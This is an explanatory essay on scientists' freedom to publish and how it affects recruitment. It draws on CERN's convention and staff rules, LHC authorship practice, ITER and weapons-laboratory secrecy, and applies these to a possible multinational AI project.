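# Freedom to publish and recruitment to international science projects, from CERN to a joint AI project

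## What is freedom to publish, and why might it decide where a scientist works?

Freedom to publish is a researcher's ability to put results in the open literature, under their own name, without an employer's veto on the content. University scientists mostly have it. Scientists in companies, government laboratories and the armed forces often have it only in part or not at all, because they work under restricted publication, which is any rule that lets an employer or a state forbid, delay or edit the release of research results. Laboratories therefore compete for staff on publication rules as well as on salary, equipment and colleagues. Some evidence suggests that scientists accept lower pay for more freedom to publish. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) compared the job offers that individual young biologists held and put the discount at about a quarter of the wage. Freedom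 to publish has become an issue in artificial intelligence because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now hold back much of their research, and because some people have proposed that states build such models together.

The words "under their own name" matter in this definition. In 1908 William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery in Dublin, published the statistical method now taught as the t-test. He signed the paper "Student" because Guinness did not let its scientists publish under their own names. Gosset did not have full freedom to publish, even though any statistician could use his result.

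### The organisation's duty and the scientist's right

An organisation can promise openness without promising its staff the freedom to publish. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model of an open international project. Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires its results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". This obliges the organisation to release results, but it doesn't specify who decides what goes into a paper, when the paper appears or whose names are on it. An organisation could comply with such a clause by releasing unsigned reports a year late.

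A duty to release results can also exclude the public. In the treaty for a European organisation to develop space launchers (FCDO, 1964), the founding states agreed that results would be "freely accessible to Member States". This clause let governments read all the results, but it didn't help an engineer who wanted to show the work to a future employer.

Scientists can have a right to release their results without a duty to do so. A company owes the public no account of its research, yet many companies let their scientists write papers. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, used survey data on more than 5,000 life and physical scientists and found that 60% of those in industry had published within a five-year span. Firms have their own reasons for allowing it. Stern describes participation in open science as a possible "ticket of admission" that gives a firm earlier and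 fuller access to discoveries made elsewhere. The 60% figure shows that publishing is not confined to universities, but it is weaker evidence of freedom, since a scientist with one paper in five years may have had four others that the company stopped.

A scientist's right to publish probably matters more for recruitment than an organisation's duty to release its results. Taxpayers and other scientists benefit from that duty whoever's name is on the results, but a physicist weighing two job offers will want to know whether she can publish her own paper.

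### Degrees of restriction

Between full freedom and full secrecy there are several common arrangements, here in rough order of severity.

- No restriction: a university mathematician posts a proof online on the evening she finishes it.
- Courtesy review: a company that funds a university laboratory has thirty days to read each manuscript and comment, and the authors may ignore the comments.
- Approval with a veto: an industrial chemist needs a signature from the legal department before she submits a paper, and the department may refuse it or strike out a paragraph.
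- Embargo, a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being allowed to release it: a sponsor holds a paper for six months while its lawyers file a patent, and then the paper goes out whole.
- Trade secrecy: a manufacturer keeps a process out of papers and patents alike, and an employee who describes it in public risks dismissal and a lawsuit.
- Classification, a state's legal restriction of information to cleared people, with criminal penalties behind it: in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption scheme that three researchers at MIT found independently and published a few years later. The scheme carries their initials, RSA, and GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in 1997.
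- Duties that outlast the job: Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let the government take his earnings, although the government did not claim in court that the book gave away classified information.

Courtesy review and approval with a veto are both forms of pre-publication review, a required check by the employer or a government before a paper may be released. Their written rules can look much alike, but they differ in who makes the final decision. The embargo's place in the list is debatable, because many scientists might prefer a long embargo to a veto that managers use often. Unlike an author who faces a veto, an author under embargo knows that the paper will appear and when. Duties that outlast the job prolong whatever restriction applied during it, and they can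 cover trade secrets as well as state secrets.

Several restrictions can also apply to the same work. Stony Brook University warns its researchers in *Publicly Available Information* that material that counts as public under export-control law may still be subject to sponsors' contracts, confidentiality terms, intellectual property restrictions or classification. Whether a scientist works at a university or a company does not settle whether they are free to publish.

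### Why the reward goes to the first to publish

Scientists care so much about publishing because it is how they earn their standing. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), where he described four norms to which scientists hold one another. Under the norm he called "communism", findings belong to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition and esteem. Since recognition depends on publication, a scientist who keeps a discovery secret breaks the norm and also forfeits that claim. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, who left important discoveries unpublished although he was completely free to publish them. Later writers admired his genius but thought him rather selfish.

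Merton inferred these norms from what scientists wrote and from what made them indignant. This evidence does not explain why ambitious people keep obeying a norm that requires them to give their discoveries away. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David worked out an answer in the 1980s and 1990s, which David (2003) restates in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*. Their argument is roughly as follows.

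A funder can see whether a researcher turns up at the laboratory but not how well she is thinking, and a year without results may come from laziness or bad luck. Paying for effort is therefore impractical beyond a minimum, and the funder has to reward results. David observes that a second miner who brings up a ton of coal earns about as much as the first, whereas a second paper that repeats the first exactly is worth far less. The reward therefore has to go to whoever was first, which economists call the rule of priority. A scientist can prove she was first only by showing her result, so nobody needs to force her to disclose it. Because rewarding only the first would leave most researchers with nothing, universities add a fixed salary, often in return for teaching, which protects researchers against the uncertainty of exploratory work.

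On this account, a scientist who accepts secrecy is still paid but gives up the credit for being first. Cocks is a clear example, because he was first but others got the credit for more than twenty years.

Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, distinguish science from technology by how urgently people disclose their findings, not by the subject or the source of the money. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, apply this distinction to military laboratories. They class these laboratories with technology, despite their public funding, because they keep their findings secret. State funding therefore does not make a laboratory part of open science, and funding from twenty states presumably would not either.

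The rule of priority has limits even where it works well. Barba Navaretti and colleagues note that scientists are reluctant to disclose partial results, for fear that a rival will use them to reach the important one. The rule therefore encourages scientists to publish finished work but may also encourage secrecy until then. The winner doesn't get all the credit either. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races in structural biology, in which separate teams had independently worked out the same molecular structure, usually a protein's, and deposited it in a shared database before either had published. The team that came second received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. The losers' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and 34% fewer if they were new to the field.

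These figures are a fair guide to how much an embargo of some months might harm a scientist whose rivals are close behind. They do not measure the harm of never publishing, because most of the losing teams still published. Each question in structural biology also has one right answer, and Hill and Stein caution that the penalty may differ in other fields. For recruitment, the most useful part of their work may be a survey of 822 structural biologists. Respondents guessed that, once they had submitted a paper, a rival would beat them to publication 27% of the time, against about 3% in the data, and they expected to lose 59% of their citations if that happened. People choose jobs based on what they believe, so if scientists in other fields are as pessimistic, an embargo will put off more candidates than its real harm would justify.

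### Three reasons to want one's name on a paper

Stern lists the rewards that come with priority: credit from later researchers, a reputation among colleagues, posts at prestigious institutions, and resources for further work. A scientist may care about only some of these, or about something not on the list. For recruitment, it helps to separate three reasons for valuing publication.

One reason to publish is that papers form a record that future employers can read. Much of what a good researcher knows is tacit skill, which outsiders have trouble judging. A list of publications lets a hiring committee or grant-making body see what a person can do without asking the current employer. Another reason is recognition from peers, which many scientists want for itself. Stern argues that the system could hardly work unless they did, because scientists' incomes stay fairly flat over a career and honours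 such as the Nobel Prize arrive late. He follows Merton in calling this desire a "taste" for science. A third reason is that publication lets others check the knowledge, build on it or apply it to a problem the author never thought of. Gosset's paper served this purpose well under a pseudonym, but did much less for his public record.

The reasons matter because, as Sauermann and Roach suggest in *The Price of Silence*, pay may replace some benefits of publishing more readily than others. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept industrial research jobs that differed only in their publishing opportunities. Answers varied a great deal, and some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Respondents' reasons for valuing publication predicted how much extra pay they wanted, even after Sauermann and Roach allowed for how important publishing was to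 each of them. Sauermann and Roach call their conjectures about what pay can replace "very preliminary" and do not rank the reasons.

A ranking is still possible by argument, though it is not a measurement. The value of a public record lies largely in later salaries and job offers, and an employer can make up for those with a higher wage now, a long contract or a generous payment on departure. Recognition is harder to replace, but there are partial substitutes. Sauermann and Roach mention patents, which increasingly earn the respect of other scientists, and a closed organisation can offer journals, reports and conferences open only to its own people. A raise does not compensate a scientist who wants the knowledge to reach others, because the benefit she cares about goes to them. A few such scientists would take the money and give it to an open laboratory, but most would probably look for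 another job.

Secrecy can also help an employer keep its staff and limit their pay. Sauermann and Roach point out that scientists who publish to advertise themselves may later ask for more money or leave. Competitors will hire away fewer staff from a laboratory whose scientists have no public record. Candidates who understand this will ask for compensation for the lost publications before they sign, so the employer may gain less than it seems.

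Publication rules therefore probably affect which scientists a laboratory attracts, as well as how much it has to pay them. Sauermann and Stephan cite a survey of graduate students in which those who planned research careers in industry cared less about publishing and independence than those who hoped to stay in universities. So a closed laboratory may fill its posts without much trouble and still miss some kinds of scientists, most likely those who publish because they want others to have the results.

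### A joint AI project

A joint AI project would be a laboratory run by several states to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the cost of computing equipment and staff, and would share control of what the laboratory built. Advocates often point to CERN as the precedent, but the project's founders could have reasons for secrecy that CERN's did not. CERN's convention keeps it out of military work, whereas a general-purpose AI model is harder to separate from military uses, because a system that is good at writing software is also good at finding the weaknesses in it. Governments that had paid for the work might want to keep a lead over those that had not, or might fear that a hostile state would copy a published method at a fraction of the cost. They might settle on something like the launcher treaty, with results shared among member governments but with no one else. Capability research,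 which makes AI systems more able, would be the obvious thing to guard. Safety research, which covers making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not, is a harder case. A test that catches a misbehaving model would be useful to every developer, but a detailed account of how a safeguard fails would also help people get past it.

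## What does CERN's convention require, and did it draw scientists?

CERN's reputation for openness rests on one sentence in Article II.1 of its convention, which bars military work and requires publication. The article leaves open who approves a paper, when it appears and whose names it carries. CERN settles those points through its staff rules, its agreements with universities and the customs of its experiments. These give individual scientists less control over publication than the treaty suggests, but thousands of physicists have still wanted to work there.

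### The two rules in Article II

Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The French version forbids activity "à fins militaires", for military purposes. John Ellis, a British theorist who spent much of his career at CERN, finds the French clearer. In his contribution to Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues' *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), he recalls visiting a research group with a CERN director-general to discuss working together. The meeting ended early because the group turned out to work on military lasers. CERN dropped another possible partner after checks showed it worked on ballistic missiles. It does accept institutes that do some military research, if a fence separates the military groups from the civilian ones.

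The convention's ban on military work covers CERN's own work and its choice of partners. A weapons designer can still read CERN's papers on magnets or radiation detectors, because the convention also requires CERN to make its results public.

That second rule requires only that the results of CERN's "experimental and theoretical work" become "generally available", so a downloadable report would satisfy it as well as a journal article. It makes no exception for patents or security. Article III does contain a security exception, but it covers only information that governments already hold, not CERN's results. Member states must help scientists and information move between them, except where a state considers that releasing its own information would harm its security.

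The sentence in Article II.1 that requires publication has not changed since 1953. The original convention appears in French and English in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), part of the Dutch government's treaty series. The convention provided for one laboratory with two accelerators, machines that drive particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. Amendments that took effect in January 1971 allowed for several laboratories and larger machines but did not change Article II.1. Any further amendment needs written acceptance from every member state, so a single government could block any weakening of the rule. A company's publication policy gives a recruit no comparable protection, since the managers who wrote it can usually rewrite it.

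### Why the founders kept reactors out

The earliest proposals were looser. When supporters of European unity met in Lausanne in December 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message calling for a joint research centre, and some of those who took up the idea had atomic energy in mind. The first volume of *History of CERN* (1987), by Armin Hermann, John Krige, Dominique Pestre and a colleague, describes how the planners settled on a large accelerator instead within about a year. Britain and France had little reason to share their atomic programmes, which had military and commercial value. West Germany, which the founders wanted as a member, was still under Allied restrictions on nuclear work. An accelerator avoided both problems, and most European countries could not afford one alone.

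In *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* (2006), Krige put more weight on American interests than he had earlier. The American physicist Isidor Rabi had urged UNESCO in 1950 to support regional laboratories. Krige argues that Rabi and officials in Washington liked the plan partly because the laboratory would do unclassified basic research, which would strengthen the science of allied countries and tie West German physicists to the West without spreading knowledge of reactors.

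The treaty fits this account. Article II confines CERN to research on high-energy particles and cosmic rays, and closely related work. Because the drafters had already excluded the subjects on which governments kept secrets, they could promise to publish the rest without giving up much. The promise may also have helped win public support. Some people in Geneva feared that a nuclear laboratory would endanger Swiss neutrality, but in June 1953 the canton voted by more than two to one to host it.

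Physicists' belief in open science surely played a part too, and most of the founders' scientific advisers would have wanted openness in any case. But openness succeeded at CERN in a field where it posed little risk to any member government. A joint AI project would have to promise openness about the subject its members wanted to keep secret.

### What a scientist at CERN may release alone

Most of the researchers who use CERN's machines are employed by universities and national institutes, which affects who has to publish. In its *General Conditions* for experiments, CERN (2008) accepts that its convention requires it to release its own results, but it requires outside institutes only to "strive to publish" theirs in open-access journals, which anyone can read without paying. The outside researchers still count as CERN personnel while they take part, so many of CERN's staff rules apply to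 them alongside their employer's.

Those rules treat statements about physics differently from statements about CERN itself. Under the 2016 text of CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007), anyone who wants to express a personal opinion about how CERN functions, or about its activities, needs written permission from the director-general, even for three years after their contract ends. A separate regulation exempts communications directly related to CERN's scientific work from the need for permission. A broader duty to avoid acts that would harm CERN morally or materially has no end date. The rules also give CERN ownership of its people's inventions, software and reports, and let the director-general set the conditions under which authors may attach their names to them. CERN revised its rules on conduct from January 2023, so the present wording may differ. Similarly, under the advice in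 CERN's *What do I do if a journalist contacts me*, staff may talk openly about the science if they tell the press office, but they must refer questions about their opinion of CERN to that office.

Probably few particle physicists mind this, because they rarely need to criticise CERN to do physics. The division would matter much more in a laboratory for AI safety research, where a researcher might well want to publish evidence that the laboratory's own model or precautions had failed. A manager could treat that paper as an opinion about the institution.

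CERN requires a light review of experimental papers before publication. At least a week before submission, the person responsible notifies the director of research and computing and the head of the experimental physics department. They can approve the paper, ask for more internal refereeing, or hold it while they consult the experiment's managers. If they don't answer in time, the authors may submit it, and in special circumstances authors can ask for a decision within two working days. The procedure doesn't allow them to refuse a paper outright, but it sets no limit on how long they can hold one.

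Authors face a much harder check from their colleagues. Each of the four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's biggest accelerator, belongs to a collaboration of universities and institutes with up to 4,000 scientists. Typically a small group analyses the data and writes a draft, reviewers from elsewhere in the collaboration question it, and then every member can comment before the managers sign it off. The paper normally lists all the qualified members in alphabetical order. A 2015 paper that combined measurements of one particle's mass from the two largest collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, had more than 5,000 authors.

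A member cannot ordinarily publish her own analysis of the collaboration's unreleased data. She may take her name off a paper she distrusts, but she can't publish one over the collaboration's objection. The review is meant to catch claims like one that leaked in 2011, when someone posted the abstract of an internal ATLAS note on a physics blog. The note claimed a sign of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades, at a mass of about 115 GeV. ATLAS had not reviewed the claim, and more data did not support it. Physicists found the particle the following year at about 125 GeV.

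So a CERN experimentalist may lack control over her results even if she has little to fear from her employer's lawyers. But unlike a company, which may prefer that nothing appears, the colleagues who review her paper will also sign it and want a correct result to appear. CERN's theorists have much more freedom, because they don't need a collaboration's data to write a paper.

Large collaborations also give individuals little public credit. A hiring committee can learn almost nothing about a candidate's work from her name in a list of 3,000 authors, so it relies on letters of recommendation, conference talks and the posts she held within the experiment. Internal notes usually list the people who did the analysis, which helps colleagues write those letters. Particle physicists have accepted this system for decades, which suggests that a closed or half-closed organisation can replace part of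 the career value of a personal publication list, at least where outside employers trust the people who write the references. Particle physics is a small field in which many of the referees and employers know each other. AI research is larger and moves faster, so references may be a weaker substitute there.

### Open papers and delayed data

CERN's other publication rules mostly push authors to release more. Authors must publish their peer-reviewed papers open access, by default under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them. CERN keeps the copyright for the benefit of the collaboration and tries to avoid handing it to a publisher. According to Sherpa's *CERN*, an entry in a database of research funders' policies, authors must also deposit their scientific documents in CERN's own repository as early as they can.

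The LHC experiments release their data later than their papers. They put part of the data online with the software needed to analyse it, and outsiders have published papers from it. Under a policy that the four main collaborations endorsed in 2020, release begins about five years after the detectors record the data. The laboratory's members regard it as a model of openness, but they accept this embargo because it gives those of them who built and ran the detectors the first chance at discoveries.

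CERN also makes exceptions for technology. Its policy on companies that want to use its inventions puts dissemination ahead of revenue where the two conflict and rules out transfers for military use (CERN, 2018). But CERN will consider an exclusive licence, limited in time and to particular uses, if a young company needs one to attract investors. A company might therefore gain sole use of a CERN engineer's invention for some years, although the treaty makes no exception for commercial value.

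### The dispute over Russian affiliations

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these arrangements. Many Western institutions suspended their work with Russian ones, and some, such as the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in France, would no longer let their scientists sign papers alongside authors from Russian institutes (Research Professional News, *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*). Because LHC papers list every member and institute, a dispute about a few names affected every paper. Albrecht and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* that the large CERN experiments put all their publications on hold.

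The results still came out. In December 2022, LHCb, one of the four main LHC experiments, posted two preprints, papers put online before a journal accepts them. They overturned LHCb's 2021 claim that certain rare particle decays conflicted with the standard theory. Mnich (2023), in *Status of the Experiments*, presents these findings to the experiments' funding agencies among the main results of the period. CERN could therefore argue that it complied with Article II throughout, because a preprint makes a result generally available. The delay affected journal publication, which matters most to people who need journal papers for a doctorate, a grant or a first permanent job.

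In February 2023 the boards of the four collaborations voted on three proposals and gave the most support to option C. *Author list in publications* (Parsamyan and Tessarotto, 2023) reproduces its terms. Authors at Russian and Belarusian institutes keep their names and ORCID numbers, which identify individual researchers. The paper replaces the employer's name with the phrase "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". Journals receive the full list of institutes privately, and the paper does not thank the Russian and Belarusian funding agencies. An institute or agency that wants proof of its contribution can ask the experiment's management for a certificate. By late April, Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, had reported that the experiments were applying the agreement.

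The LHC experiments could have chosen otherwise. Belle II, a particle physics experiment in Japan, dropped every author's affiliation so that no country stood out. Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024), in *A Science4Peace initiative*, prefer this solution and call the LHC decision discriminatory. They also point to experiments outside CERN that kept listing every institute. They are campaigning against scientific sanctions, and their criticism is strongest on behalf of the institutes, which lost public recognition while individual authors kept theirs. For someone choosing an employer, it is more worrying that the collaborations could not agree for about a year on how to print an author list, and that no rule obliged them to decide sooner.

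Scientists lost far more when they were excluded from the work itself. In December 2023 CERN's governing council, made up of its member states, decided not to renew its agreements with Belarus and Russia, which ran out in June and November 2024. The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts Russia* (2024) gives CERN's figure of fewer than 500 scientists at Russian institutes, about 3% of a community of around 17,000. Ali and colleagues object that these scientists lost access to data they had helped to record, with detectors they had helped to build, and so lost credit for later discoveries. Altmann and colleagues, who include several of the same campaigners, know of one earlier case in which CERN excluded a country, when it followed a UN Security Council decision against Serbia and Montenegro in 1993.

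T-invariant, a Russian science magazine, reports that CERN issued no new passes to physicists and students from Russian and Belarusian institutions, but those who already had passes in mid-2022 could keep working there until the end of November 2024. In the magazine's *Political particle accelerator* (2024), Fedor Ratnikov, a member of LHCb, estimates that a third of young people had left high-energy physics. He calls the estimate subjective, and it does not separate the effect of CERN's decision from that of the war, which led many educated Russians to emigrate.

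Article II of CERN's convention opens the laboratory's results to everyone but gives no one a right to take part, so it did not help scientists at Russian institutes. Russia was never a member state, and its institutes worked at CERN under agreements that lapsed unless both sides renewed them. Ali and colleagues list ITER, a fusion reactor project in which Russia is a full member by treaty, among the projects where cooperation continued. This comparison is only suggestive, because ITER's member states also had money and equipment at stake. Still, a researcher whose country was not a core member of a joint AI project would have good reason to ask how long her access would last, whatever the project promised about publication.

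### The clauses at ITER, SESAME and JINR

Other international laboratories have varied CERN's formula. ITER belongs to China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, which are building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Fusion, unlike particle physics, might one day support an industry. ITER's *Article 10 Information and Intellectual Property* requires the organisation to publish its scientific results or make them widely available, but only after "a reasonable period of time" to obtain legal protection, such as a patent. The article doesn't define that period, so a scientist there can expect her results to appear eventually, but can't tell from the treaty whether that means three months or three years.

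ITER's clause is probably a closer precedent for an AI project than CERN's, because AI systems already have commercial value. It also shows that states that compete in industry can agree to publish after a delay. But it wasn't written for results that governments want to keep secret permanently, and patents would be little use for those because a patent discloses the invention.

SESAME, a research centre in Jordan whose members have included Iran, Israel, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority, produces intense X-rays for studying materials and living matter. Its founders modelled it on CERN, and its statutes closely follow CERN's in excluding military work and requiring the release of results. Openness also helps members who distrust each other, because if everyone can read the results, no government needs to worry that a rival is getting them privately.

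The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), in Dubna near Moscow, was the Soviet bloc's counterpart to CERN. Altmann and colleagues cite its declaration that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". The declaration restricts how results are used but does not in itself require the institute to release them. It is also hard to enforce, because scientists cannot control who uses their papers after publication. CERN's rule against military work is easier to apply, since CERN can check its own projects and partners.

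### Did openness draw people to CERN?

Ellis thinks the convention did draw scientists. He writes that some 12,000 external researchers, from more than 100 countries, come because CERN offers peaceful international research in fundamental science. He also thinks CERN can host teams from states hostile to each other, such as India and Pakistan, because it refuses military work. In the same collection, Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, the German accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, writes that many physicists chose fundamental research because it was strictly non-military, and that they would have to think about leaving if DESY accepted military projects.

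Both men know the field well, but they wrote to defend bans on military research, and neither offers a survey or a count. Their testimony is also more about weapons than about publication. A physicist might refuse to work on missiles but be willing to wait two years to publish a paper, or the reverse.

The publication rule may not have done much to draw scientists to CERN, because physicists anywhere can read its results without joining an experiment. People join for things they can't get by reading, such as using the machine, having a say in what the experiment looks for, and being listed as authors. The LHC reaches higher energies than any other collider, so anyone who wants to work at those energies has to join one of its experiments.

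Physicists also published freely from CERN's early rivals, Brookhaven and Berkeley in the United States, which had the leading accelerators in the 1950s. Many of CERN's founders worried about losing young Europeans to America. A publication clause could not have kept young physicists at home, because they could publish in either place. Europe needed a comparable machine, and the founders proposed to build one.

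Later moves fit the view that scientists came to CERN for its machines. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger machine than the LHC, in 1993. Many American physicists then turned to the LHC, and in 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to it. CERN's publication clause had been the same for forty years, so it can't explain why they came when they did. John Adams, who led the building of CERN's first large synchrotron, had come from Harwell, a British atomic laboratory where some of the work was secret. He seems to have moved for the machines, leaving in the early 1960s to run a fusion laboratory in England and returning at the end of the decade to build a still larger accelerator.

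CERN does not rely on openness to recruit its own employees. Its staff rules provide indefinite contracts, family allowances, help with school fees and an extra payment for people who move from abroad. Some combination of these benefits, the colleagues and the equipment must explain much of CERN's appeal to employees.

No published study appears to separate the effect of CERN's openness on recruitment from the effects of its machines, people and funding. This would be hard to do with recruitment records, because CERN's publication rule has never changed and rival laboratories had similar rules. A researcher would have to ask physicists about hypothetical jobs that differed only in their publication rules, as Sauermann and Roach did with junior scientists.

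Openness still mattered, because CERN depends on people it does not employ. The universities that pay them expect publications, and doctoral students need theses that examiners can read. Had CERN classified its results, many of these people could not have come. Openness probably did more to make it possible for physicists to work at CERN than to make them want to. A joint AI project that hired its own staff on long contracts would depend less on universities, and might lose fewer people to secrecy than CERN would have. If it hoped to borrow academics for a year or two, or to train doctoral students, it would face the same constraint as CERN.

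## How did weapons laboratories recruit scientists who could not publish freely?

CERN's founders could promise openness because they left out the subjects that governments wanted to keep secret. American weapons laboratories worked on those subjects under the strictest limits on publication, yet they have found staff for eighty years. They offered unusual machines, good colleagues, steady jobs and a sense of national purpose, and they funded some research that their scientists could publish. It is hard to say how much each mattered, because the laboratories offered them together.

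### The Atomic Energy Act and a physicist's record

Nuclear physicists began to hold back papers before any law required it. American journals started to withhold articles on uranium in 1940, and TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because so little non-secret research was left. Scientists whose papers were withheld mostly kept their credit. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley submitted their first paper on plutonium in January 1941, and the journal held it until 1946, then printed it with the original date of receipt. Seaborg shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

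The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this voluntary arrangement. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Most American information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data were secret from the moment anyone produced them until the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided that it could safely release them. CERN's Article II later made openness the default. The FBI had to investigate people before they could work with restricted data under a government contract. A person who passed the data on to help a foreign country faced up to twenty years in prison, and a jury could recommend death if the aim was to injure the United States.

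The same section of the Act also called for the government to encourage the exchange of scientific information. The section was titled "Dissemination of Information" in the original bill, but Congress changed this to "Control of Information" after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein describes the system that followed as a continuing argument over what to release, and the AEC released a great deal.

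The effect on a physicist's record therefore depended on the problem she worked on. Someone who measured a general property of atomic nuclei might publish after a review, perhaps a year or two late, while a weapons designer might never publish the main work of her career. Even the most famous designers had trouble proving what they had done. In March 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam wrote the Los Alamos report that set out the principle of the hydrogen bomb. They later disagreed about who deserved the credit, and outsiders can't settle the matter from the report because the government has released it only with heavy deletions.

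### Why staff left Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946

Histories of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, commonly say that its staff fell from a wartime peak of more than 3,000 to about 1,000 in 1946. These round numbers include soldiers and technicians, so they do not show how many physicists left. Among the senior scientists who left, Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman went to Cornell, Enrico Fermi to Chicago and Victor Weisskopf to MIT.

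Secrecy is only one possible reason that staff left Los Alamos after the war. The scientists had come to build a bomb before Germany did, and by September 1945 the war was over. Congress had not yet decided who would run the laboratory, or whether it would continue. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Norris Bradbury thought he might be its last director when he succeeded Robert Oppenheimer that autumn. Many of the younger technical staff were soldiers whom the army had drafted out of university. *Nuclear testing continues*, a historical article from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, describes them as very eager to finish their education. Their departure hurt Los Alamos badly, and during 1946 Bradbury wrote several letters about the loss of technical staff to General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project.

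Living conditions were also poor. In February 1946 the town's water lines froze for weeks, and residents collected water in buckets from tank trucks. According to the laboratory history *Los Alamos*, the freeze turned resentment of the town's management into further departures. In May Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay for people who left to travel home. This gave undecided staff a reason to leave that summer, so his deadline probably caused some of the 1946 departures.

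The timing also counts against secrecy as the main cause. Scientists had accepted much tighter rules during the war, when army censors read their letters, and they left just as the government began declassifying wartime research. Several of those who went to universities, including Bethe and Fermi, came back as consultants, which meant keeping their clearances. Teller complained mainly about the programme. He wanted a large effort on the hydrogen bomb or frequent tests of ordinary atomic bombs, and he left for Chicago when Bradbury could promise neither. The laboratory grew again in the 1950s under the same Act.

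Secrecy could still have mattered indirectly. A physicist might accept it as a wartime duty but not for a whole career, and a young one who hoped to become a professor needed papers. Consultants avoided this problem by publishing from their universities and doing secret work in the summer. Secrecy probably made universities more attractive, but nobody appears to have surveyed the people who left, so it is unknown how many of them left because of it.

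### What Bradbury offered

Bradbury tried to attract scientists by running Los Alamos as a weapons laboratory that also did basic research. He kept the University of California as the employer, although the government provided the money, and he remained director until 1970. Julig (2024), in *LANL's unsung second leader still made headlines in 'The New Mexican'*, credits him with turning the town into a place where scientists would want to live and the laboratory into an institution for science beyond weapons. McClenahan, in *Los Alamos University Provided Top-Notch Technical Education*, recounts a simple early measure in which the laboratory's scientists taught courses to soldiers awaiting discharge. The town stayed behind guarded gates until 1957, according to the Department of Energy, which now owns the laboratory.

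Frederick Reines's career shows how the policy could benefit a weapons scientist. After working on bomb tests, Reines asked in 1951 for time away from his duties to think about a fundamental problem. He and his colleague Clyde Cowan decided to look for the neutrino, a particle that theorists had predicted twenty years earlier but no one had detected. They announced its detection in *Science* in 1956, and Reines received a Nobel Prize for the work in 1995. He had left Los Alamos in 1959 to head a university physics department. The open research that attracts scientists to a closed laboratory also gives them a public record they can take elsewhere.

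The largest investment of this kind was the Los Alamos Meson Physics Facility, an accelerator half a mile long that first reached full energy in 1972. It produced mesons, short-lived particles that physicists use to probe the atomic nucleus. Louis Rosen, the Los Alamos physicist who campaigned for it, argued that the laboratory needed first-rate basic research to keep attracting good people. Physicists from universities and from abroad came to use it and published their results. From the late 1970s, weapons scientists also used its beam for their own experiments. The machine itself attracted scientists, as CERN's accelerators did, so the facility is weak evidence about how much freedom to publish mattered.

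Weapons laboratories also had attractions unrelated to open science. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in California in 1952 under a thirty-year-old director, Herbert York. Young physicists could take charge of large projects there much sooner than at a university. Livermore and Los Alamos also bought or built some of the fastest computers in the world. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore in the late 1980s, reports in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that weapons scientists often said they chose the work because the physics was interesting, the equipment was good and they disliked academic competition for jobs and grants. Their politics varied more than he had expected. But everyone he studied had accepted the job, so his interviews can't show how many physicists refused because of the secrecy or the bombs.

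### Publication inside closed organisations

The laboratories also built a substitute for open publication. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a "classified community" of secret conferences and publications, and committees whose members overlapped. A physicist with a security clearance could present results, face criticism from experts at other laboratories and become well known among a few hundred people. In Westwick's account, most scientists went along with this system out of practicality and patriotism.

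The secret research community was large. Galison (2004) guessed in *Removing Knowledge* that the classified literature is at least as big as the open one and probably much bigger, though he admitted that nobody has a good count. *Secret Science*, a journal editorial, says that secret research probably rivals every other major sector of research in hours worked. Both are rough judgements, but even a much smaller total would mean that a great many scientists have accepted such work. The editorial also notes that Wellerstein chose to write his history without a security clearance, because a clearance would have limited what he could print.

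Internal journals give a scientist readers and reviewers, but they do little for her standing outside. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has a peer-reviewed classified journal on cybersecurity called JSCoRE. When the NSA released the journal's tables of contents, it blacked out many of the titles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*. An author whose title is withheld can't even list the article on a CV. One of the withheld titles had already appeared in a public report by another government office, so the redactions went further than secrecy required.

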